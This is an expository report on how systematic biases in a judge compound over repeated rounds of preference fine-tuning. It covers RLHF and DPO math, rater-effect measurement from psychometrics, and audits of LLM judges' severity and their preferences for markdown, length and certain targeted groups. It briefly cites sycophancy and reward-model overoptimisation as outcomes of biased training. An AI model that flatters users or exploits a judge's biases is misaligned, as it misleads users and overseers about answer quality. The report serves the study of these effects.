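# How a judge's systematic biases compound over repeated rounds of preference fine-tuning

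## The training loop, the judge and the kinds of error a judge makes

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of its answers are better. It follows pretraining, which produces a model that can continue any text, and usually a shorter stage that teaches the model to answer questions instead of continuing them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People find it hard to write a rule for tact or for the right amount of detail, but fairly easy to say which of two answers does better on either, and RLHF requires only these comparisons.

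Developers usually repeat preference fine-tuning. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 2 went through five rounds of RLHF, and that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. Repetition is risky if whoever compares the answers consistently prefers something other than quality, such as length or agreement with the user. Each round then rewards that feature again, on answers from a model that earlier rounds have already pushed the same way. The preference may compound, or it may level off after a round or two. To tell which, we need a fairly exact picture of what happens in a round.

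### One round

The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *judge* is whatever scores or compares its answers. The judge may be a person, a language model prompted to evaluate, or a *reward model*, a model trained to predict a judge's choices.

A round begins with a batch of prompts. OpenAI used about 33,000 for the comparisons behind InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 1,000 per round in a small controlled experiment. The policy writes two or more answers to each prompt, which differ because a language model picks its words with some randomness. The judge compares the answers in pairs and picks a winner and a loser from each. An update then changes the policy to make answers like the winners more probable relative to answers like the losers, and the updated policy answers the next batch.

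Human raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but most pipelines keep only the direction of the preference. Lambert's chapter on preference data also notes that the preferred answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. When two answers are equal in substance, the model learns only whatever feature swayed the judge, perhaps a tidy layout.

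Many judges are now language models because they cost less than human judges. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a language model less than a cent.

### From comparisons to a reward

Training needs a number for each answer, and a pile of wins and losses does not supply one directly. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a reward r and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend on the gap between their rewards:

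P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 0 gives two answers equal chances of winning. A gap of 0.5 gives the better answer a 62% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the better answer's odds of winning, so reward is measured in *log-odds* units.

Only differences in score between answers to the same prompt affect training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding to the reward any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training aims for. A judge who marks every answer to a prompt two points too low, an error known as *severity* in educational testing, therefore does no harm here. The harmful errors are those that mark some kinds of answer up or down relative to others.

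With a reward in hand, the standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the *reference model*, normally the policy as it stood before training. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). In plain words, the policy should collect as much reward as it can while paying a charge for every departure from where it started. The charge exists because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text in its training data, and because a policy free to chase reward alone tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number η, the *optimisation strength*, sets how cheap departures are. (Papers disagree on notation: Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/η,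 while Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for η itself.)

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(η r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. An ideal round thus takes the reference model's answers and reweights them by their reward. Take two answers that the reference model writes equally often, one of them worth a full unit more. With η = 1 the better answer ends up e ≈ 2.7 times as common as the other; with η = 2, about 7.4 times. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but cannot create one.

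### Two ways of meeting the objective

The older method is reinforcement learning on a reward model. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add an output layer that returns a single number, and train it so that its scores make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the penalty is subtracted from each score. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the answers with high net scores more likely. This method needs a lot of memory. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that must be in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect.

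Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. The trick is to read the exact solution backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must be

r(y) = (1/η) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is awkward to compute, but it cancels as soon as one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry formula asks only for that difference. So the policy can stand in for the reward model. Training adjusts π directly until

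σ( (1/η) × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))] )

is high for the recorded pairs of winner w and loser l. Each step pushes the winner's probability up relative to the loser's, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

In theory the two routes lead to the same policy, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this depends on an implicit assumption. In practice they differ somewhat. Lambert judges DPO and its relatives to be "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. He also notes that DPO often lowers the probability of the winning answer as well as the losing one, though by less, which shifts probability to answers that no judge has seen. When the judge is biased, the route matters less than one might hope, because the bias is in the judge's choices and both methods fit those choices as closely as they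 can.

### Three loops

What does differ is who judges the second round, and the third.

In the simplest loop, developers train one reward model, or write one evaluation prompt for a language model, and use it as the judge in every round while the policy changes. Iterative DPO began this way, with an external reward model that labelled each new batch of pairs. The judge's preferences stay the same, but its accuracy may change because the policy drifts towards kinds of answer that were rare or absent when developers fitted the reward model.

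A second design refits the judge every round. In the cycle Wolf and colleagues describe, the latest policy writes pairs of answers, labellers compare them, developers train a new reward model on the comparisons, and the policy trains against it. Developers can train the new reward model on the latest labels only or on all labels so far, take the reward from the newest model or from an average over several, and resume training the policy where it left off or restart from the original. Fresh labels fix a reward model that scores unfamiliar text badly, but they don't remove a preference that the labellers themselves hold, because the new reward model learns that preference again from the new labels. Wolf and colleagues' experiment cannot test this second problem, since a larger "gold" reward model both supplies the labels and defines true quality.

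The third loop has no outside judge after the start. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes four answers to each prompt and then, given an evaluation prompt, scores them from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores tie. DPO trains the next policy on these pairs, of which there were 3,964 in the first such round and 6,942 in the second. The updated policy then becomes the next judge. Its judgement may improve from round to round, as Yuan and colleagues hoped, but its preferences may also shift, and there is no fixed outside judge to reveal this.

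### Random error and systematic bias

Every judge makes mistakes, most of which are harmless in aggregate. Suppose a policy ends 20% of its answers with a closing summary that repeats what the answer has just said. In this report, a *trait* is a feature, such as this summary, that a judge rewards although it adds no quality. If the policy produces 10,000 pairs of otherwise equally good answers, both answers have the summary in 400 pairs, neither does in 6,400, and exactly one does in 3,200. The policy can learn about summaries only from those 3,200 mixed pairs.

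If a judge has no preference about summaries and decides between equally good answers more or less by coin toss, its errors are random. It will pick the answer with the summary in about 1,600 of the mixed pairs, give or take about 28 by chance. Each verdict is arbitrary, but together the verdicts show almost no preference for or against summaries, and the share favoring the summary tends to get closer to one half as the number of pairs grows.

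Now suppose the judge slightly favors answers with summaries, giving them an extra reward of 0.5 log-odds units, called the *bias bonus*, b. The judge now picks the answer with the summary 62% of the time, or in about 1,992 mixed pairs. The excess of 392 is fourteen times the chance variation. Among all 10,000 winners, 24% have a summary, compared with 16% of the losers. More data would not remove the bias. With a million pairs, the share of mixed pairs won by the answer with the summary would settle closer to 62%, and a reward model would learn the bonus more precisely. This is *systematic bias*, an error that goes in the same direction across many answers.

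Random error still slows training, but training moves in the right direction. If one answer should win 73% of the time and the judge reverses a fifth of its verdicts at random, the answer's observed share of wins falls to 64%, and the apparent reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.57.

The distinction matters because several common precautions reduce only random error. Lambert describes running a language-model judge at a sampling temperature of 0, so that it always gives its most probable verdict. Yuan and colleagues instead scored each answer three times and took the average. Both methods make a judge more consistent, which can strengthen a bias. If the judge's 62% comes from randomness within each verdict, a majority vote over three verdicts raises it to 68%, and a temperature of 0 raises it to 100%. Shuffling the order of the two answers works better against a bias toward whichever comes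 first, because the bias is then unrelated to any feature of the answers and becomes random error. Shuffling doesn't reduce a bias toward summaries, because a summary is part of the answer and moves with it.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human comparisons to a large volume of AI ones does not in general correct the AI judge's bias and may reinforce it. In the running example, adding 500 comparisons from people who don't favor summaries to the judge's 10,000 lowers the summary's share of wins in mixed pairs only from 62.2% to 61.7%, because the judge's comparisons still far outnumber the human ones.

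Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. This is a sensible first guess, but it may not always hold. Lambert's list of biases that raters pass on to models includes sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), which Shapira and colleagues also trace to human labels. People disagree with one another more than copies of one language model do, which makes their errors look random, but they can also share preferences that bias their labels in the same direction.

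After one round, the policy in the example will write closing summaries in more than 20% of its answers. The effect of the second round is harder to predict. If the share has reached, say, 50%, then half of all pairs are mixed instead of 32%, so the judge has more chances to apply its bonus. But the penalty may still tie the policy to the original reference model, which wrote summaries in only 20% of its answers. And if nearly every answer ended with a summary, few pairs would be mixed and the bonus would rarely affect the judge's choice. Whether the share climbs towards 100% or settles at a lower level depends on how the judge, penalty and starting point are set up.

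## How severity, halo and drift are measured in panels of human raters

Whether closing summaries spread depends first on the judge, so anyone who runs the fine-tuning loop needs to measure the judge's errors. Psychologists have worked on this problem for about a century, because examiners and employers also rely on judgement where there is nothing objective to count. They developed their methods for panels of people marking essays or performances, but the mathematics doesn't require a human rater.

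### The classical errors

*Severity* is a rater's general tendency to score the same work lower than other raters would, and *leniency* is the opposite. The terms date from around 1930, but psychologists still disagreed about how to define them half a century later. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from the late 1970s. Some defined leniency as scoring people above their true level of performance, which nobody can observe. Others compared the average score with the midpoint of the scale. That comparison makes sense only if the average employee is mediocre, which employers try to prevent through selection and training.

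*Halo* occurs when a rater's overall impression of someone affects scores that are meant to be separate. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, using officers' ratings of their men. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence and physique are probably much less closely related than that, so much the same good or bad impression seems to have shaped several of the judge's scores.

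Some raters are severe only towards certain kinds of work or people. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) describes this as a preference for subjects with certain characteristics, though it is more commonly called *differential severity*. Raters may also bunch their marks around the middle of the scale, or mark erratically. In their two-part tutorial, *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, Myford and Wolfe (2003) show how to study all of these effects with one family of models.

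Differential severity matters most for preference fine-tuning, because general severity cancels out within a pair. The bonus for closing summaries in the running example is one case of differential severity. Halo matters when the judge scores several criteria separately, because a tidy summary may then also raise the scores for accuracy and helpfulness.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for test questions with right and wrong answers. For an essay marked on a scale of whole numbers, it reads

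ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

Here P(k) is the probability that the rater gives mark k, and P(k−1) the probability of the next mark down. The other terms are:

- θ, the quality of the essay (in an examination, the candidate's ability);
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion or task, since it may be harder to do well on argument than on spelling;
- α, the severity of the rater;
- τ(k), the extra difficulty of the step from k−1 to k, which is large if raters seldom award the higher of the two marks.

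All four are in log-odds units and add together, so one more unit of severity has the same effect as one less unit of quality.

Suppose two raters mark the same essay from 0 to 4 on each of ten equally difficult criteria. The essay's quality is θ = 1, the criteria have δ = 0, and the four steps are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. One rater is lenient, with α = −0.5, and the other severe, with α = 0.5. For the lenient rater, the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so a 3 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 2. For the severe rater they are 0, so the two marks are equally likely. The same calculation for the other steps gives an average mark of about 3.2 from the lenient rater and 2.5 from the severe one, or totals of about 32 and 25 out of 40 over the ten criteria.

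To adjust the marks, an analyst works backwards from each rater's average to θ − α. The model predicts an average of 3.2 when θ − α = 1.47, and an average of 2.5 when θ − α = 0.55. Adding back each rater's severity gives 1.47 − 0.5 = 0.97 and 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05. Both are close to the true quality of 1, and the small differences come from rounding the totals to whole marks. Real raters would seldom agree this well after adjustment, because ten marks from one rater leave a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 in the estimate of an essay's quality.

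An exam board could instead train its raters until they all mark alike. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the guide to Linacre's software, contrasts raters who are supposed to be "scoring machines" with raters who act as independent experts. The model suits independent experts because it allows each rater a personal standard and corrects for it afterwards, provided that the rater applies it steadily. Some raters don't, so the guide also recommends checking how well the marks fit the model.

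### Why raters must share some essays

The example assumed the two severities were known. In practice the analyst has to estimate them from the marks, and this works only if the raters mark some of the same essays.

If the lenient rater marks essays 1 to 30, the severe rater marks essays 31 to 60, and the averages are again 3.2 and 2.5, the second rater may be one unit more severe or the second batch of essays may be one unit worse. Both explanations predict the same marks, so marking another thousand essays in the same way would not distinguish them.

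Severity is often hard to measure in workplaces because each manager rates only their own staff. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, a note on research by Hung and Wang (2012), describes five managers who rated 238 workers on four occasions. One manager was the most severe every time. The note concludes that this manager's staff were at a disadvantage if workers were equally good in every department. The same pattern would appear if this manager's staff were weaker.

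If both raters mark ten of the essays, any consistent gap between their marks on those essays has to come from the raters, because the quality is the same for both. With ten criteria per essay, the difference in severity can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.5 from one shared essay and about 0.17 from ten. The raters don't both have to mark every essay, and they can even be compared indirectly if a third rater marks some of each one's essays.

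Essays marked by both raters, however, reveal only the differences between them. If both raters became one unit more severe, the marks would look exactly as they would if every essay were one unit worse. Analysts usually set the panel's average severity to zero by convention, so the estimates can't show whether the panel as a whole is too harsh. Checking that requires essays whose quality is known from a source outside the panel.

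The same limit applies to differential severity, where it does more damage. Add a term to the model so that a rater gives an extra b to essays with a closing summary:

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − α + b·x − τ(k)

with x = 1 if the essay has a summary and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the severe rater has b = 0.5, as the judge in the running example does, and the lenient rater has b = 0. On shared essays without summaries the raters differ by 1 unit. On shared essays with summaries they differ by 0.5. The analyst can tell that the two raters treat summaries differently, but can't tell from the marks alone whether the severe rater is rewarding summaries or the lenient rater is penalising them. And if both raters had b = 0.5, the gap would be 1 unit everywhere. The model would fit well, the raters would appear to agree about summaries, and essays with summaries would come out half a unit better than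 they are.

High agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence against bias. Saal and colleagues quote several earlier researchers who reached this view on other grounds, including one who warned that a rating scale's apparent reliability may come from bias.

The b in this formula corresponds to the bias bonus in pairwise comparison. If a rater marks two answers to the same prompt independently as pass or fail, and passes exactly one, the odds that it is the first are e^(θ₁ − θ₂). This is the Bradley–Terry formula; the rater's severity and the task's difficulty cancel because they apply equally to both answers. If the answers are equally good and only the first has a summary, b does not cancel, and the odds are e^0.5, as in the running example. On longer marking scales, the units of b for marks and for pairwise comparisons are not interchangeable, so a b estimated from marks out of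 ten needs conversion before it is used to predict choices between pairs.

### Reading halo from the residuals

Halo is harder to measure than severity. Saal and colleagues found four different statistics in use for it. They also describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. The first form produced less halo when it was measured by the correlations between scores for different qualities, but the second produced less when it was measured by how much each sergeant's scores for one person varied. A third method showed no difference between the forms.

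Raw correlations can overstate halo because good qualities often do go together. A student who argues well may also spell well, and a rater who gives high marks for both is then correct. Murphy et al., reviewing the research on halo, conclude that studies had not separated this true halo from illusory halo, and recommend that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures for now.

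A rater model partly solves this problem because it removes the effect of overall quality first. Once the analyst has estimated every θ, δ, α and τ, the model gives an expected mark for each rater, essay and criterion. The *residual* is the actual mark minus the expected one. If the model is right, residuals are noise, and a rater's residual for spelling on an essay should not help predict that rater's residual for argument. If one rater's residuals on an essay are high for all ten criteria while other raters' are not, that rater probably formed a good impression of the essay and marked everything accordingly.

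Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, build this pattern into the model. They add one term for each combination of rater and subject, which shifts all of that rater's marks for that subject in the same direction. This term can represent halo, although it would also pick up a rater's dislike of the topic or a grudge against the writer. A separate term for each combination of subject and criterion covers real differences that all raters should notice, such as when an essay's spelling is better than everything else in it.

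Even modest halo reduces the information in a set of marks. In the earlier example, if the severe rater's overall impression of each essay varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the residuals on any two criteria correlate at about 0.18. Ten marks with that correlation carry only about as much information as four independent ones. An analyst who ignores halo will report standard errors that are too small and may find differences between essays that aren't there.

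The method depends on having several raters per essay. With only one, a favourable impression raises all the marks together, just as high quality would, so the model's estimate of quality is too high. The same happens when something irrelevant, such as neat handwriting, gives every rater the same favourable impression.

### Modelling drift

So far each rater has had one fixed severity. *Drift* is a change in how a rater scores over time. The simplest way to model it is to give each rater a separate severity α(t) for each day or session.

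If a rater marks only a few essays a day, these daily estimates jump about. One remedy is to treat severity as a chain, in which each day's value comes from a normal distribution centred on the previous day's:

α(t) ~ Normal(α(t−1), σ)

The standard deviation σ describes how much that rater's severity tends to drift. Suppose the severity was 0.5 on Monday, and Tuesday's marks alone suggest 1.1 with a standard error of 0.3. For a steady rater with σ = 0.1, the model estimates Tuesday's severity at 0.56, treating most of the apparent change as chance. For an erratic rater with σ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.98. The analyst estimates σ from the marks, but with only a few days of data the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. When σ is low, the severity estimates also adjust slowly to a sudden change, such as one that follows new marking instructions.

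Another approach is to test whether a rater has changed. The usual statistic divides the change in estimated severity by its standard error:

z = (α₂ − α₁) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A value beyond ±1.96 counts as drift at the conventional 5% level. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tried Rasch-based tests on simulated marks, where they knew which raters had changed and how. The tests rarely flagged raters who had not changed. They were useful for detecting raters who behaved differently at the beginning or end of scoring, and raters who changed how much they used the extremes of the scale, particularly when the effects were moderate or large.

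The tests were much worse at detecting practice and fatigue, which make raters more or less accurate as they go on. The chance of detecting such a rater exceeded one half only when the effect was very large. One likely reason is that a tired rater's marks become more scattered without becoming higher or lower on average, and a change in scatter takes more data to detect than a change in the average. Considerable fatigue may therefore be present even when these tests find none. Mignemi and colleagues' model instead allows raters' ability to distinguish good work from bad to change smoothly over the rating sequence. It also allows a rater's mark to depend on the quality of the previous piece of work, as when an average essay looks poor after an excellent one.

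All these methods need a fixed point of comparison. If every essay marked on Friday is new, lower marks that day may mean harsher raters or worse essays. Testing organisations therefore have raters rescore some earlier responses. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) studies statistics for comparing the old and new scores.

### How much real raters drift

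Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, analysed one of the longest records of rater behaviour, from the speaking test of Finland's National Certificates of Language Proficiency. It covers 45 rating sessions from 2009 to 2019, with 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. Their behaviour could also depend on who the lead examiner was and on whether training and rating took place on site or remotely. Some apparent drift in individual raters may therefore come from how the rating is organised.

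A group average can also hide large changes in individual raters. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of the writing paper in a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict a rater's behaviour from one year to the next. Beginners may not change steadily in one direction. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2022) tracked 30 novices through four rounds of a certification programme and found a nonlinear, three-stage pattern. Measuring only before and after training would have missed this pattern.

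In *The Role of Time on Performance Assessment (Self, Peer, And Teacher)*, Şevgin and Şata (2023) found that drift was common among student raters in Türkiye. Over six weeks, 47 trainee teachers and their instructor scored presentations by 20 groups on ten criteria. Twenty-six of the trainees drifted at least once relative to the first week, but the instructor didn't. Nineteen of the 26 became more lenient, four became more severe, and three moved in both directions.

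The count of 26 is probably somewhat too high. Most raters had up to five comparisons with week one, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nobody had drifted, up to about 11 of the 48 might still have been flagged as drifting. But chance would not produce such a lopsided split between leniency and severity. Better presentations could explain a general rise in marks, since different groups presented each week, but then the instructor's marks should have risen as well.

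Trained markers can instead become more severe over time. Şevgin and Şata summarise a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000), in which 16 raters scored the writing of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. Ten raters' severity changed significantly over that period, and nine of those ten became more severe. Neither study establishes the reason for the contrast, though friendship among the students and tiredness among the markers could explain it.

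Statistically detectable drift may still be too small to matter. In *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (2019), Palermo, Bunch and Ridge examined three successive administrations of a school test used in several US states. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient depending on which quality they were scoring. Measurement Incorporated, where the three worked, describes the method in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019). Raters scored benchmark responses that experts had already marked, which gave the study an outside standard that a panel lacks on its own. The cumulative effect on students was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points, perhaps partly because shifts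 in opposite directions cancelled out.

The size and direction of drift differ between settings, and sometimes between criteria within one test, so nobody could have predicted the American raters' behavior from the Turkish students', or the reverse. An auditor can use the methods from this literature but has to measure each new judge separately.

An effect of less than one point in several hundred is reassuring for a school test because each error affects a score only once. A severe rater may lower a candidate's score by a few marks, which can be serious near the pass mark, but the candidate is not then trained on those marks and marked again by the same rater. In the model, θ stays fixed while the raters vary around it. In preference fine-tuning, a bias that would be negligible in an exam can act again in every round.

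## Measuring an AI judge's biases before training

The best time to look for a judge's bias is before the first round, when the policy has not yet learned from it. Language models are easier to test than human raters because a model can mark every essay in a set as many times as the auditor wants, so the auditor doesn't have to work out which raters have essays in common.

A full audit has two parts. In one, the judge scores work that people have already scored, and the auditor estimates the judge's severity, halo effect and stability, as they would for a human rater. This shows how the judge uses its scale but can easily miss a bias toward a particular trait, such as a closing summary. So the auditor also creates pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected trait and counts how often the judge picks the answer that has it.

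### The judge as an essay marker

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited 12 language models from four providers as if they were exam markers. The models scored 977 Portuguese essays by students practising for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 1000 points, and 1,400 English student essays, each already marked by two trained raters. Every model scored every essay at least three times, except for one whose provider withdrew access before the English essays. The study took about 110,000 model calls and cost roughly $460.

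The judges differed widely in severity. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B marked an average of 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. The exam has five criteria, each marked in steps of 40 points, so this 219-point gap is about one step per criterion. On the English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by 1% or less. Eleven judges would be expected to span a wider range than two raters, but after adjusting for this, Sunkavalli still found that the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

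Correlation with the human scores lay between .47 and .56 for all twelve models, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have found them almost interchangeable. But subtracting a constant from every score doesn't affect correlation, so a judge can take 200 points off every essay without changing it.

Much of this spread is harmless in preference fine-tuning, because a judge's general severity cancels when it marks both answers in a pair. Severity matters if the training loop uses marks on their own, for example by keeping only answers that score above 7 out of 10, or if different judges mark the two answers. A new version of the same model can count as a different judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the Portuguese essays 45 points higher than version 4 did, but version 4.6 marked them 133 points lower than version 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor.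 The other two updates lowered marks by 71 and 19 points. Because updates moved marks in different directions, even within one model family, an estimate of one version's severity can't be reused for the next.

The judges' severity also depended on how good the essay was. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a person marked too low by mistake, and any second rater will tend to mark those higher. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern held for all 11 judges on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last.

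When a judge understates the difference in quality between good and bad answers, its bias toward a trait has more effect on which answer it prefers. Suppose one answer is better by 1 log-odds unit, but the judge scores the gap as only 0.5. If the judge also adds 0.5 for a closing summary, and only the worse answer has one, the two answers tie.

The halo result is less clear. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria, which averaged .26 on the Portuguese essays. In the planned comparison with trained raters on the English essays, the judges showed slightly more halo than the people. But the judges had marked different essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli had them mark two of the English sets on the same criteria as the people. This time the judges showed less halo. Their median was .19 on one set, against .36 and .47 for the two human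 raters, and .37 on the other, against .53 and .59. The same people's halo had been between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human marks alone. Because the estimates depend so much on the method, they can't show whether judges or people have more halo, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open.

### Anchor essays and separate calls

Sunkavalli also tested remedies, the simplest of which is to measure the judge's average error on a few human-scored essays and subtract it from all later marks. The judges' root-mean-square error on new Portuguese essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 of these anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Correcting the judge's scale with a straight line instead of a constant reduced the error to 154, while a more flexible correction overfitted and left it at 178.

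A small anchor set removes most of the error that any anchor set can remove, but a large error remains. Some of it is probably in the human scores, which came from online correction services with no record of who marked each essay. With a pass mark of 600, essays that people had passed but one severe judge failed made up 56% of the whole set. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the judge then also passed essays that people had failed, which made up another 16% of the set.

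Subtracting a constant does nothing in a loop that only compares answers, and it leaves the bonus for a summary intact.

Halo has a different remedy, which is to score each criterion in a separate call. Six of the cheaper judges had scored all five criteria in a single call. When Sunkavalli had them use separate calls, median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Separate calls make it harder for a tidy summary to raise the marks for accuracy, though the judge may still reward the summary under clarity. They also require five calls instead of one.

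Repeating the same call helped much less. Nine of the twelve judges gave adequately reproducible scores on a single call, and the other three did when two calls were averaged. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's average over three calls was further from one trained rater's marks than the other trained rater's marks were.

### Severity that depends on the subject

An anchor set can also reveal differential severity if people have scored enough examples of each kind. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Earlier researchers had used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty from these ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol kept those estimates fixed and had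 nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the same questions.

All nine models were less severe than the median human rater. A higher score means a more hateful comment, so lower severity means the models flagged comments more readily than people did. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52), and so closer to the human raters.

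Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for the group that a comment targets. It works like the term for closing summaries in the rater model, but covers 14 groups, including religions, ethnicities and sexualities. Across nine models, 82 of the 126 terms differed significantly from zero, while chance would produce about 13 at the loosest significance threshold they marked. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. Most flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less ready to flag than predicted, and the less capable ones more ready.

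A policy trained against one of these judges would probably learn different limits for different groups. But the terms measure only how far a judge differs from a human panel, which may have its own biases.

Changing a judge's instructions can also change its biases. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the ten questions so that genocide came first, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly more reluctant to flag comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses fell by nearly half. In Sunkavalli's study, rewording the Portuguese instructions barely changed the ranking of judges by severity (τ = .89, where 1 means an identical ranking), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (τ = .56). An auditor should therefore test the judge with the exact prompt that the training loop will use.

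### Pairs that differ in one trait

Matched pairs can reveal a judge's biases without human scores for every trait it might reward, which few datasets have. The auditor takes an answer, makes a copy that differs only in the trait being tested, and asks the judge which is better. If the trait adds no quality, any consistent preference for one version is bias.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applied this to five judges using answers to 50 questions. To test style, Soumik presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it runs from −1 to +1. To test length, Soumik had a language model pad answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. Two people also chose between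 markdown and prose in 30 of the style pairs.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Markdown chosen in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | | | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than people did. The human figure is rough because it rests on 60 verdicts from two people, one of whom was Soumik. But even the top of its margin of error, about 70%, is below the rates of all four judges. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests that using markdown makes little difference to readers.

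Some of the preference for markdown may still be reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, where lists and headings might help, and showed no preference in creative writing. The human sample is too small to show whether people make the same distinction.

The length results differ more from judge to judge. Two judges slightly preferred the shorter answer, and the other three clearly preferred the padded one. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version in 88–100% of cases.

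Soumik found little position bias (at most 0.04) when showing each judge the same answer twice, but identical answers make a tie likely. Order evidently still affects verdicts when the answers differ. On 400 real pairs, GPT-4o called 4% of them ties when it saw one order. When Soumik ran both orders and recorded a tie wherever the verdicts conflicted, the figure rose to 21%.

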